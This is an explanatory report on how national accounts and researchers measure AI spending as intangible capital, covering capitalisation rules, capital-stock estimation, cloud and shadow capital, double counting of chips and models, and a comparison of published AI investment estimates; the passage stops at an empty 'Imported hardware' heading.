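# Measuring AI investment as intangible capital to forecast AI progress

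## What does it mean to treat AI capability as capital?

Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets that have no physical form, such as software, research results, data and ways of organizing work. Statisticians have long measured buildings and machines in the national accounts, the tables used to calculate a country's gross domestic product (GDP), and over the past three decades they have gradually added intangibles. A company that trains an AI model also spends money now on something intangible that it expects to use later. Economists have therefore begun to ask whether the methods they use for software and research would work for AI, and whether estimating the accumulated stock of AI capital would help forecast what AI will be able to do or how fast the rest of the economy will adopt it.

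### Investment and current spending

National accountants divide what a business buys for production into intermediate consumption and investment. Intermediate consumption covers the goods and services that current production uses up, such as flour in a bakery. Investment, or capital formation, is spending that creates an asset for use in production over more than a year, such as the bakery's oven. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the international accounting standard, defines a fixed asset by its repeated use in production rather than by how long it physically lasts. Software can therefore qualify because a firm runs it repeatedly, while coal cannot because a power station can burn it only once, even though it keeps for centuries.

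Classing AI spending as an investment rather than a current expense raises measured GDP. Suppose a firm sells 100 worth of output, pays 50 in wages and buys 30 worth of services from other firms. If the services all count as a current expense, the firm contributes 70 to GDP (100 less 30) and makes a profit of 20. Now suppose that 20 of the 30 went into building a forecasting model that the firm will use for three years. If accountants treat the model as an investment, they no longer subtract its cost, so the firm's contribution rises to 90 and its profit for the year, before depreciation, rises to 40, even though its payments haven't changed.

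Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2005), in *Measuring Capital and Technology*, draw on the theory of saving to define investment as any use of resources that lowers consumption today in order to raise it later. This definition covers both machines and ideas, whether the firm buys them or makes them.

A trained AI model seems to qualify as capital. Developers spend money on engineers' wages, data, chip time and electricity to produce the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, and can then run those weights many millions of times. (The electricity used to answer a single customer query doesn't qualify, because it is gone when the answer arrives.) The stock of such models is model capital. A redesigned workflow can qualify too. An insurer that spends a year rebuilding its claims department around an AI system handles claims the new way for years afterwards. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini,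 Corrado and colleagues, 2026) calls the lasting value of redesigned processes, training and management practice organizational capital. It treats spending on them as investment because the returns last, although official statisticians mostly class that spending as intermediate consumption.

*Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2009) responds to three reasonable objections to treating intangibles as capital. The first is that firms make many intangibles for their own use (own-account investment), so there is no sale price to observe. But firms also put up some of their own buildings, and those still count as capital. The second is that many people can use the same piece of knowledge at once, so one more unit of output requires no more of it. Firms still pay to increase their knowledge, because it improves the product or the process. The third is that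 knowledge leaks to competitors, so the firm that paid may not collect the full benefit. The spending still raises future output, whoever earns the money from it.

These replies settle how to classify the spending, but they do much less to establish what the asset is worth. When there is no sale, statisticians usually value the asset at what it cost to make, a method called sum-of-costs valuation. This works if firms invest sensibly. Corrado and colleagues assumed that a firm keeps investing until the last dollar just pays for itself in future user costs, where user cost is the price of using one unit of capital for one period, whether the firm rents it or owns it. They conceded that an economist in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter, who saw innovation as a disruptive contest, might reject this assumption. AI is an obvious case where it might fail. If AI developers, the companies that train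 general-purpose models, are spending to win a race, the cost of a model could be a poor guide to its value, either too high or too low.

The one-year rule is also awkward because, read strictly, it would exclude a model that its developer replaces within months. But that model may have written code or generated training data for its successor, and the staff who built it keep what they learned. The 2009 framework allows for this because it treats the existing stock of knowledge as an input to making new knowledge.

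### The three groups of intangibles

Many things count as assets if the rule is "anything that raises future output". Corrado and colleagues counted nine types in 2005 and put them in three groups, which most later work has kept. The dollar amounts below are their 2009 estimates of what US businesses invested. The last column is a rough mapping onto AI.

| Group | Contents | Investment per year, 2000–03 | Nearest AI counterpart |
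|---|---|---|---|
| Computerized information | Software and databases | $173 billion | Trained models, curated data |
| Innovative property | Scientific research, and also designs, films and new financial products | $468 billion | Research on algorithms and training methods |
| Economic competencies | Brands, staff training, organizational structure | $586 billion | Work redesigned around AI, staff trained to use it |

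A frontier model doesn't fit neatly into one asset category because it is the product of both research and software development. AI investment still has no standard definition as a separate asset, according to the OECD's *Investment*, a 2026 chapter on investment in its member countries. The spending is spread across computer equipment, software and databases, and research.

Not all spending in a group counts as investment. Corrado and colleagues used studies of how long advertising affects sales to judge that only about 60 percent of advertising spending had effects lasting more than a year. Advertising for "this week's sale" is intermediate consumption. For software that firms write themselves, US statisticians assumed that the relevant staff spend half their time on development. The evidence is weakest for organizational structure, the category that matters most for the spread of AI. Corrado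 and colleagues assumed that managers devote some of their time to improving the organization, so they used executive pay to value the part that firms build for themselves. They estimated it at $210 billion a year for the late 1990s, with a range from $105 billion to $345 billion.

Even so, adding the intangibles that official statisticians left out raised the measured output of US nonfarm businesses by 12 percent in 2000–03, compared with roughly 5 percent in the 1950s.

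Official accounts have been slow to include parts of this list. The 1993 edition of the international standard added software (van de Ven, 2022), and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, followed in October 1999 (BEA, *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment*). The 2008 edition added research, and BEA adopted that change on July 31, 2013. BEA (2013) argued that research can be owned, lasts a long time and is used repeatedly in production, reasons that would fit an AI model fairly well. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) endorsed the edition that adds data, and *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) gives 2029–2030 as the target for putting it into practice. Countries have needed around five years to apply each new rule, which is a long time in AI.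 Staff training, brands and organizational structure remain outside GDP.

### From yearly spending to a stock

Investment is a flow, measured per year, and capital is a stock, measured at a given date. Forecasters need to keep the two apart because investment can rise as a share of output while growth in the capital stock slows. *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?* (van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, 2024), a study of eleven advanced economies, compares 1996–2007 with 2011–2019. Between those periods, United States investment in technology-related intangibles such as software and research rose from 5.6 to 7.1 percent of value added in the market sector, but yearly growth of the corresponding capital stock, adjusted for prices, fell from 4.0 to 2.9 percent.

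Statisticians get from the flow to the stock with the perpetual inventory method. They take last year's stock, subtract what it lost through ageing, and add this year's investment after adjusting it for price:

K(t) = (1 − d) K(t − 1) + I(t) / P(t)

K is the capital stock, I is the money spent on investment, and d is the depreciation rate, the share of its value that the stock loses each year. P is the deflator, a price index used to convert money into a quantity of constant quality. Depreciation includes obsolescence, the loss of value when something better appears. A model's weights do not wear out, so nearly all AI depreciation is obsolescence.

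A hypothetical company starts with no AI capital and spends 100 on models in the first year and 200 in the second. Its stock depreciates by 33 percent a year. Corrado and colleagues used this rate for computerized information other than software, borrowing BEA's assumption for software that firms write for themselves. With the price index set at 1 in the first year, the first-year stock is 100, of which 67 survives into the second. If prices have not changed, the new spending adds 200 and the stock is 267. If the price of a given amount of model capability has halved, the same spending adds 400 and the stock is 467, which is 75 percent larger.

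Changing the depreciation rate as well gives the following second-year stocks:

| Depreciation rate | Prices unchanged | Prices halve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280 | 480 |
| 33% | 267 | 467 |
| 60% | 240 | 440 |

Price matters far more than depreciation in this table, but only because spending is growing so fast that the old stock counts for little. If prices stay fixed and spending keeps doubling every year, the stock settles at 1.67 times the latest year's spending with 20 percent depreciation and 1.25 times with 60 percent. If spending levels off instead, the two multiples are 5 and 1.67. So while spending is growing fast, most of the error in the estimate comes from the price index, and errors in the depreciation rate become important once that growth ends.

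Halving the price also raises the measured quantity of capital while lowering its money value. The 467 units would cost about 234 to replace at second-year prices, less than the 267 that the stock is worth if prices hold steady. An investor valuing a developer's models for sale needs the money value, while someone forecasting what those models can do needs the quantity, which is no more accurate than the price index used to calculate it.

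The method also requires an assumption about when an investment becomes productive. For simplicity, Corrado and colleagues assumed that this happens as soon as the firm makes the investment, but they noted that other researchers had allowed a one-year delay for research. If spending doubles every year, a one-year delay would halve the latest addition to the stock.

### Compute, and two kinds of forecast

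Most people who forecast AI measure compute instead of capital. Compute is computing work or capacity, measured in arithmetic operations or in equivalents of a standard chip. Forecasters estimate how many operations went into training a model, or how many chips a company has. These are physical quantities, so they don't need a price index, and an analyst can often estimate a chip count from sales or the size of a data center without waiting for a statistical agency. But a count of operations leaves out better data and algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. It also leaves out organizational changes, such as the insurer's new claims department.

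Compute and investment overlap. Bontadini and colleagues define AI capital as a combination of software, data and compute, and what a developer spends on chip time is part of the cost of its models. An investment series therefore improves on a chip count only if it captures something the chip count misses, and if the benefit of that extra coverage outweighs the added error from prices and depreciation.

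How well either indicator works depends on the forecast. A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do and when, such as the year a model could carry out a month-long research project unaided. A diffusion forecast is about how widely and productively the economy will use AI. Bontadini and colleagues build this distinction into their model of the economy. An upstream sector makes AI capital, partly by using AI, and a downstream sector uses that capital to produce everything else. Only the downstream sector has organizational capital as an input. When AI improves, its user cost falls, but downstream firms can take advantage of this only as fast as they reorganize.

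A handful of companies make most of the world's investment in frontier models. Total AI investment could therefore double because those companies trained larger models, even if the typical firm changed nothing. The total might be a decent guide to capability that year, but it would be a bad guide to diffusion. Spending on reorganization, by contrast, is a bad guide to capability, because a thousand insurers could rebuild their claims departments around last year's model without making the best model any better.

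Capital stocks are sums, which creates a problem specific to forecasting capability. If five developers each pay to discover the same training method, statisticians who value assets at cost will count it five times, although it advances the frontier only once. Total spending can still be informative about the frontier if the duplicated share stays steady, which is an empirical question.

Computers are the standard precedent for a long gap between capability and diffusion. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains reached those statistics only in the mid-1990s. An index of chip performance in 1987 would have accurately tracked what computers could do, but it would have been a misleading guide to their near-term effect on output. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes the same sequence for AI, in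 which measured productivity falls while firms pay to redesign work and retrain staff, and the gains arrive later. According to the US Census Bureau survey that Brookings cites, about 18 percent of American firms in December 2025 had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was above 35 percent in the information sector and between 10 and 15 percent in manufacturing and retail, although firms in all of these industries could buy access to the same models.

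## How do national accounts record spending on AI today?

Statisticians already count much AI spending as investment, but under other names. They classify a payment by what it produces, who owns the result and how long the contract runs, and give little weight to its purpose. Two firms that use the same model in the same way can therefore report different amounts of investment.

### What the international standard covers

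The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (ISWGNA) maintains the international standard for national accounts, the System of National Accounts (SNA). ISWGNA's *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024) compares the asset lists of the 2008 and 2025 SNA. The 2008 list has no entry for AI, though a trained model could be recorded as software or as research. The 2025 list renames one class "Computer software, including artificial intelligence systems" and adds a line for AI beneath it.

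| Item | 2008 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Fixed asset | Fixed asset |
| Software | Fixed asset | Fixed asset |
| AI systems | No line of their own | A line within software |
| Databases | Fixed asset | Fixed asset |
| The data in a database | Not an asset | Fixed asset if used for more than a year |
| Process redesign | Not an asset | Not an asset |

The separate line for AI makes models easier to see in the accounts but doesn't widen what counts as investment. ISWGNA expected only a handful of changes to affect GDP, and these include the change for data but not the one for AI. Singh (2025) explains that the 2008 edition recognized databases as assets but not the information they contain.

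The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a consultation draft of the new edition's chapter on digital products, classes AI systems as software because a program controls them, even though they often include data and hardware. It still classes equipment with built-in AI as equipment, so a delivery robot would go under machinery, and the AI line would not include the model that steers it.

The draft also treats data that a developer buys as a fixed asset if the developer acquires a copy with general rights to use it in production for more than a year. Non-exclusive access for a limited purpose usually counts as a service. Many licences for training text seem to fall near the line between the two. Firms produce most data themselves, and statisticians value that data at cost.

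According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the draft justified separate AI figures partly by the need to study AI's effect on labor markets. At least one commenter asked how a figure for AI assets would help with that, and the drafters promised clearer wording. The question is fair, because the figure would show how much AI software a country's firms own but not which jobs it affects.

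There are also no figures for AI software to put in the national accounts yet. *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, Strassner's presentation for the International Monetary Fund, lists experimental estimates of AI software as a high-priority next step.

### American practice

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) describes how BEA handles AI. The paper treats AI as something that leads firms to invest in familiar types of assets, such as research, software and chipmaking machinery, rather than as a type of asset itself. It works through three examples.

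| Transaction | Investment | Intermediate consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telecom company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer-service program | $100 in software | $20 of rent, power and the like, bought by the software firm | $100 |
| The telecom company develops the program itself | $50 in research, $50 in software | None | $100 |
| A software firm licenses an AI code generator for three months and sells a custom program for $100 | $100 in software | $25 for the licence | $100 |

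The $25 licence in the last example is intermediate consumption because it lasts only three months. Investment still includes its cost, as part of the $100 price of the finished program. GDP counts the $25 once, as value added at the AI company, and the other $75 as value added at the software firm. Highfill and colleagues warn against reading the $25 as AI's whole contribution. If the code generator made the programmers more productive, the gain is part of the software firm's profit, and nobody can separate it out.

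Statisticians value software that a firm writes for its own use, called own-account software, at what it cost to produce. If an AI tool halves the cost of writing a program, it also halves the investment recorded in money terms, although the firm has the same program. A good deflator would correct the measured quantity of investment. Own-account software is a large category, at $97.4 billion of American private investment in 2024, according to BEA figures in FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025).

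BEA cannot isolate AI in its existing supply and use tables, which track what each industry makes and buys. The tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade, but they have no category for AI alone. Highfill and colleagues consider a satellite account, which would supplement the headline figures without changing them. To compile it, BEA would choose the relevant products, estimate the AI share of each, and work out which industries made them.

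Estimating the AI share is the difficult step. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips, and chip companies' annual reports may not separate American production from foreign. In the National Science Foundation's 2019 survey, 2,590 companies reported doing AI research, but the foundation has not asked about it consistently since. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, still found no AI-only product categories and expected new government surveys to take many years. Anyone who wants a series for AI capital before then has to build it from company accounts and private data.

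### An AI developer's year

Suppose an American developer spends 600 in a year. It pays researchers 100 and pays a domestic cloud company 200 for the compute in a training run. It buys 300 of imported chips, which arrive in December, too late for the run. By the end of the year it has a new model but no sales.

Researchers' wages are labor income, but they enter measured investment because statisticians value the model at what it cost to make. BEA's own-account example suggests that work on the underlying algorithms counts as research and work on the finished program counts as software. This split doesn't affect total investment. Only time spent making a lasting asset counts, so the months a researcher spends fixing customers' problems add nothing to investment.

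The accounts correctly record the rented compute twice. It is intermediate consumption because the developer bought a service and used it up, and it is also investment because its cost is part of the value of the resulting model. Statisticians can count it as investment only if they know what the compute was for. BEA takes its research figures mainly from National Science Foundation surveys of spending, so these figures depend heavily on how the developer fills in the form. The US estimates own-account software by scaling up from programmers' working time, which could easily give too low a figure for a product that costs more in compute than in wages.

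The chips count as investment in equipment as soon as the developer buys them. They add 300 to the capital stock but nothing to that year's GDP, because they are imported and statisticians subtract imports.

Total investment is therefore 600, with 300 for the model and 300 for the chips. Subtracting the imports leaves a contribution to GDP of 300. Adding up value added gives the same answer. The developer used 200 of purchased services to produce a model worth 300, so it added 100, and the cloud company and its domestic suppliers added the other 200.

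If statisticians counted the wages but missed the compute, they would value the model at 100, and the contribution to GDP would fall to 100. If they missed the model altogether, the contribution would fall to zero. The capital stock would include the chips in all three cases. Official figures therefore probably capture an AI developer's hardware better than its models, which may limit how much investment data can add to a chip count.

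After releasing the model, the developer will probably use the December chips partly to answer customers, which is a current cost, and partly for training. The chips' purchase price doesn't show how their use is split between the two.

### A bank's year

A bank that adopts AI has more varied bills. Bontadini and colleagues, whose 2026 paper is a preliminary draft, divide such spending into four types:

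- Own-account assets are the software, data, research and trained models that a firm makes for itself. The SNA already covers them in principle.
- AI services used in production are the model access and rented compute that a firm uses up in its daily business.
- AI services used to build assets are the same kinds of service, bought to make something that lasts, such as a fine-tuned model (an existing model that the firm has trained further on its own material).
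- Organizational investment covers redesigned processes, retrained staff and other changes that the firm needs before AI pays off.

The table applies these types to the bank.

| What the bank pays for | Type | Treatment in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Model access, billed by use | AI services used in production | Intermediate consumption |
| Its engineers' time on fine-tuning | Own-account assets | Investment |
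| Cloud fees for fine-tuning | AI services used to build assets | Investment in principle, often left as intermediate consumption |
| Consultants who redesign the loan department | Organizational investment | Intermediate consumption |
| An outside firm that retrains staff | Organizational investment | Intermediate consumption |
| Employees' wages during retraining | Organizational investment | Labor cost; the asset goes unrecorded |

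A single monthly bill from a model provider can cover both loan officers' everyday queries, which are economically a current cost, and a fine-tuning run, which is investment. Bontadini and colleagues point out that statisticians usually treat the whole bill as a current cost. They think statistical agencies can fix this within the existing rules if they can find out what share of cloud bills goes into building assets.

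The consultants' fee counts as investment in software if they write a custom program for the bank, but as the purchase of a service if they deliver a new way of approving loans. The bank's own books may draw the line elsewhere. According to ISWGNA's *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* (2023), the guidance note behind the new cloud rules, business accounting standards capitalize the costs of moving to the cloud. In the national accounts, statisticians must include the software part of those costs, but planning costs are likely to be organizational capital, which is out of scope. Totals for AI investment based on company reports will therefore differ from those based on official data, even if neither contains mistakes.

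Retraining is the part of the bank's AI spending that shows up least in the national accounts. While employees learn the new system, the bank pays their wages but gets less work from them. Statisticians record the wages and the lower output, but no offsetting asset. Economists who want to include this spending have to use data from outside the official accounts, such as EU KLEMS & INTANProd, a research database that adds organizational capital and other missing intangibles as far as its sources allow.

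### Rented AI and shadow capital

Most of the AI capital the bank uses belongs to other companies. The model provider or its cloud supplier owns the weights and the servers, and the bank pays to use them. Cloud computing has been shifting ownership in this way for years. According to ISWGNA's 2023 note, the stock of computer hardware in the American industry group that includes cloud companies grew by 25 percent a year in the decade to 2019, after adjusting for prices, compared with an average of 2.3 percent in other industry groups. Those other industries had partly switched from owning computers to renting them.

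Part of what the bank pays is in effect rent on this capital. Statisticians record the whole payment as intermediate consumption, so none of the capital appears on the bank's side. Bontadini and colleagues call the missing amount shadow capital and define it with a simple equation:

M = r × K

M is what AI-using firms pay for AI services in a year. K is the shadow capital, which those firms use but don't own, and r is the yearly user cost per dollar of that capital. If the bank pays $10 million a year and the user cost is 50 cents, its shadow capital is $20 million. If the user cost is 80 cents, it is $12.5 million. Payments are fairly easy to observe, but the user cost depends on how fast models lose value and on the return their owners require, so the accuracy of an estimate of K depends on the assumptions about both.

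The equation also shows that official figures understate AI capital income in the industries that use AI and overstate it in the industry that produces it, if income is assigned to where the capital is used. Suppose the bank pays 100 in wages, earns 5 from AI capital that it owns and pays 10 for AI services. Its recorded income from AI capital is 5 percent of wages, but including the 10 would raise it to 15 percent. The provider's recorded profit includes the 10 instead. This is a problem for anyone who uses capital income shares to judge how widely AI has spread.

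The two errors roughly cancel for the economy as a whole. Bontadini and colleagues note an exception when providers earn more than a competitive return, perhaps because they have few rivals. Capital's share of national income could then rise without a matching rise in the capital that users appear to have.

The official treatment is defensible. The provider owns the servers and receives the income, and statisticians treat short-term truck rentals in much the same way. The resulting figures show who owns AI capital, which is useful for studying who profits from it, but forecasting diffusion requires data on who uses it.

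A provider's price also covers electricity, support staff and other running costs, so the full 10 is best read as an upper limit on the amount to move to the bank's capital income. Bontadini and colleagues accept that only part of the payment may be a charge for capital.

Foreign trade widens the gap. If the provider's data center is abroad, the bank's country records an import of computing services and no AI capital. Cloud companies can also move work between countries without the customer knowing. ISWGNA's *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* therefore advises statisticians to go by who was paid when they can't tell where the computing took place. But the billing address may have more to do with tax than with where the servers are, so using such data would badly distort estimates of where AI capital is located. ISWGNA's 2023 note cites an estimate that Ireland and the Netherlands,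 with 2 percent of the GDP of OECD countries, accounted for 53 percent of those countries' exports of computer services in 2016.

### Which cloud contracts count as investment

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts counts some rented technology as the user's investment. The main case is a long-term contract for dedicated servers. If the user bears the operating risk, the United Nations draft treats the contract as a financial lease, so the user counts as the owner of the servers and the servers count as its investment. The same test applies to a cloud company that leases a data center building.

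This could matter for AI developers, which reserve large clusters for years. But if the cloud company carries the operating risk, it remains the owner, however long the contract runs. According to ISWGNA's 2023 note, the SNA's criteria are narrower than those of business accounting, so a developer might list a cluster among its own assets while statisticians assign it to the cloud company.

National accounts treat a software licence as an asset of the user if it lasts more than a year, even if the software runs in the cloud. ISWGNA's compilation guidance also includes one-year licences, because they often renew automatically and the available data rarely distinguish them from longer ones. Shorter licences are intermediate consumption.

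Most AI use falls outside these provisions. A firm that pays by the query has no dedicated server and no long licence. Bontadini and colleagues consider pay-per-query use the fastest-growing part of AI-related cloud spending, and they put subscriptions to general-purpose models in the same group. An annual subscription could count as investment or intermediate consumption, depending on whether the contract grants a software licence or only access to a service. A bank could therefore move its spending from intermediate consumption to investment by changing its contract, even if its staff used the model in the same way.

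The new rules will be hard to apply because they depend on telling short-term cloud contracts from long-term ones. The European Union's statistical office surveyed member states in September 2025, and ISWGNA reports that the roughly half that replied had trouble making this distinction.

### Counting chips and models together

When statisticians value AI models at cost, that cost includes the use of the chips that trained them. Adding companies' spending on chips to the value of the models they train, as a measure of total AI investment, therefore counts some of the same resources twice.

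Take a developer that buys 300 of chips and uses them only for training. The chips wear out evenly over three years, and the developer pays researchers 100 a year. Each year's model costs 200, made up of 100 in wages and 100 in lost chip value. (A full calculation would add a return on the money tied up in the chips.)

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
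| Spending on wages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Total spending | 400 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Investment in models, at cost | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Chip investment plus model investment | 500 | 200 | 200 | 900 |

The developer has spent 600, but the combined series totals 900 because it counts the chips once when they are bought and again as they wear out. In the second and third years, the combined figure is double what the developer spends, so a boom in chip purchases would keep inflating measured AI investment after the buying had stopped.

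National accountants accept this overlap in GDP, which is measured before subtracting depreciation. They remove it in net domestic product by subtracting the chips' 300 of lost value. Capital stocks also avoid it. At the end of the first year, the developer has chips worth 200 and, if the model has not yet lost value, a model worth 200, which together equal the 400 it has spent. A forecaster can therefore add the depreciated stocks of chips and models, but should subtract the chip costs before adding the yearly investment figures.

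The overlap is only partial in practice. If the chips were used half the time to answer customers' queries, only half of their cost would go into models, and the double count would be 150 instead of 300. Renting chips doesn't remove the problem, because the cloud company's chip purchases count as investment and the developer's model is valued at cost, which includes the cloud company's fees. Bontadini and colleagues avoid a similar duplication in their revenue estimates for 2025. Their total of $72 billion covers AI software and services and excludes about $180 billion of chip sales.

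Training data can also be counted more than once. Under the United Nations draft, statisticians should record the data separately from the model, because a developer may use it again, but they may include a database in the model's cost if it has no other use. Elsewhere, the draft includes the cost of acquiring data in the value of any intellectual property the firm develops from it. During the consultation, a respondent objected to an apparent inconsistency in the treatment of data embedded in other assets. According to the United Nations report, the drafters replied that there was none but promised to review the wording. If a developer trains three models on one collection of text, unclear wording could lead statisticians to count the cost of that text four times, once as data and once in each model.

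## How much is invested in AI capability, and how reliable are the figures?

Two estimates of AI spending in the United States in 2023 differ by a factor of more than eight. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), estimates about $37 billion, which is the rental value of the work that AI chips did that year. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, a paper by OECD and European Commission staff (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), estimates about €314 billion, which is an estimated AI share of all American investment in research, software, computers and telecommunications equipment.

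Other researchers start from company accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, compiles figures on capital spending by large technology companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the costs of individual developers.

| Source | Scope | Method | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | All AI compute in the US | Data-center power converted into chip-hours, valued at rental prices | 2023 | $36.9 billion |
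| | | | 2024 | $90.5 billion |
| | | | 2025 | $219.2 billion |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Research and training compute in the US | Half of the total above | 2025 | $109.6 billion |
| Fonteneau and colleagues | EU: skills, research, data and equipment, other intangibles | AI shares applied to official totals | 2023 | €257 billion (range 220–294) |
| Fonteneau and colleagues | US: research, software and equipment only | AI shares applied to official totals | 2023 | €314 billion |
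| Carpinelli and colleagues | Capital spending of large technology companies, for all purposes | Company accounts | 2024 | $245 billion |
| Epoch AI | Anthropic's research compute | Press reports of company figures | 2025 | $4.1 billion |

Most of the differences come from scope. The $245 billion in capital spending includes data centers outside the US and servers that have nothing to do with AI. Timing matters too. Capital spending includes the full price of a server in the year the company buys it, while a rental value spreads the cost over the years of use, so capital spending runs well ahead of rental value during a building boom.

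European estimates vary just as much. The European Commission's AI Watch project put EU investment in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. The method that Fonteneau and colleagues use gives about €28 billion for software and databases alone in 2019. Since the higher estimate is for the earlier year, growth in investment can't explain the gap.

Only two rows in the table come close to measuring investment in AI capability: the research half of Korinek and McKelvey's total, and Epoch AI's figure for a single developer.

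### From electricity to model capital

Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity because, for a given mix of AI chips, the amount of computing rises in line with the power the chips draw. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They take projections of data-center electricity use. From each chip type's power rating and its share of the installed stock, they work out how many hours the chips ran.
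2. They multiply those chip-hours by the price of renting a chip of that type for an hour.
3. They assign half of the compute to serving models, which means answering users' queries, and half to research, which includes training.

Suppose a data center draws 150 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts once its share of cooling and other equipment is included. The site can run 100,000 chips, which supply 876 million chip-hours a year. At $2 an hour, their rental value is about $1.75 billion, and half of that, $876 million, counts as investment in models.

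For the whole country, this method gives growth of just over 140 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. Physical compute grew faster because newer chips do more work per dollar of rent. It rose from the equivalent of 1.09 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit) in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025.

Each step adds some error. The electricity projections date from 2024, so the estimate for 2025 is partly a forecast. For rents, Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract rate they could find for each chip type and hold it constant. Using the lowest rate is reasonable because large customers negotiate private discounts, but holding it constant leaves out any change in a given chip's rent. Carpinelli and colleagues also found that suppliers quoted from $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for equivalent racks of 72 Nvidia chips, so the choice of price list alone could change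 the total by half.

As a check, Korinek and McKelvey built a second series from worldwide chip sales, and they consider the two consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage. But world spending grew by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, or about tenfold over the two years, while American spending grew about sixfold. If both series were exact, the American share of the world total would have fallen by more than 40 percent. The method is probably better at estimating the scale of spending than its growth rate.

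The third step matters most for measuring capability and has the least evidence. Korinek and McKelvey say that the split of compute between research and serving customers is largely unobserved and that they relied on anecdotal accounts. Every ten percentage points added to the research share in 2025 would move about $22 billion into investment in models. An error in the share would affect growth rates only if it changed over time. If research had fallen from 60 percent of compute in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, as companies gained customers, spending on research compute would have quadrupled instead of growing sixfold.

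Korinek and McKelvey treat the research half as investment in model capital, much as national accountants already capitalize research. They include everything that goes into developing models, and most of it goes to work other than the training run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list this other work: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. Counting all of it makes sense for a forecaster, because developers can still learn what to try next from a failed experiment. But this spending can double without the largest training run doubling.

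The $109.6 billion also leaves out researchers' wages and purchased data, so a full sum-of-costs figure would be higher.

Korinek and McKelvey also use these estimates to calculate what they call AI GDP. They treat all AI activity as an island economy that imports electricity, labor and chips from the human economy and exports AI services to it. In 2025 the island invested $109.6 billion in models and sold services worth $164.4 billion. Adding these and subtracting $23.2 billion for power and labor gives an AI GDP of $250.7 billion. Chips don't affect the total because they count as both an import and an investment. The sales figure is also an assumption. Korinek and McKelvey set it at 1.5 times the compute used for serving, based on what is known about companies' profit margins.

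### AI shares of official totals

Fonteneau and colleagues instead start with official totals for existing categories of spending, such as software, and multiply each by an estimate of the share related to AI. For research, they average AI's share of a country's patents and its share of the country's scientific publications. In Germany these were 2.5 percent and 15.1 percent, so they count about 8.8 percent of all German research investment, or €10.8 billion, as AI research. For software and equipment, they divide the number of AI patents by the number of patents in information and communication technology (ICT).

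The EU total of €257 billion for 2023 breaks down as follows:

| Category | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Skills: pay of AI specialists and teachers, corporate training | €105.3 billion | 41% |
| Data and equipment, including software | €95.4 billion | 37% |
| Research | €33.4 billion | 13% |
| Other intangibles: organizational capital, brands, design | €22.9 billion | 9% |

Businesses accounted for about 73 percent of the total and the public sector for the rest.

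This definition of investment is much broader than the one in the national accounts. It includes specialists' entire pay, not just the part that goes into making lasting assets. Some of that pay is probably counted again under software, because statisticians value software that organisations make for their own use at cost. Excluding skills and other intangibles, the figure is €314 billion for the US and €129 billion for the EU.

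Anyone can repeat the method from public data, for many countries at once, but its estimates of AI's share of software investment are weak. Fonteneau and colleagues assume that if 15 percent of software patents relate to AI, so does 15 percent of the value of software on the market. This assumption clearly fails in small countries. Lithuania had a third more AI patents than ICT patents, which is possible because the two counts use different definitions. The method therefore estimates Lithuania's investment in AI software at €1.74 billion, more than the roughly €1.3 billion investment in all software used to calculate it. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents, so the method estimates their investment in AI software at zero.

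The largest item, €101 billion for the pay of AI specialists, is estimated from an even weaker proxy. No country-level count of these specialists was available, so Fonteneau and colleagues used the number of places on university courses with AI content in 2020–21. By this measure, AI specialists made up 57 percent of Romania's ICT specialists with degrees and none of Slovenia's.

The EU total is less sensitive to the choice of proxies than the country figures are. Using a different set lowers the total by only 6 percent, but raises Romania's figure by 77 percent and lowers Greece's by 35 percent. The published range of €220–294 billion understates the real uncertainty. Fonteneau and colleagues obtained it by raising and lowering each AI share by a percentage equal to its standard deviation across countries. When a share averages only 3 percent, that standard deviation is tiny, even if the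 share is several times higher in one country than in another. The range for organizational capital is therefore very narrow, although this is one of the hardest items to measure.

The approach is also a poor guide to change over time. Measured investment in data and equipment dipped in 2023, which Fonteneau and colleagues attribute largely to a fall in AI's share of patents. Measured organizational capital for AI doubled between 2019 and 2023, but this figure is total organizational capital multiplied by AI's share of patents. If every insurer in a country rebuilt its claims department around AI and nobody filed a patent, most of that work would be missing from the figures.

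### Imported hardware

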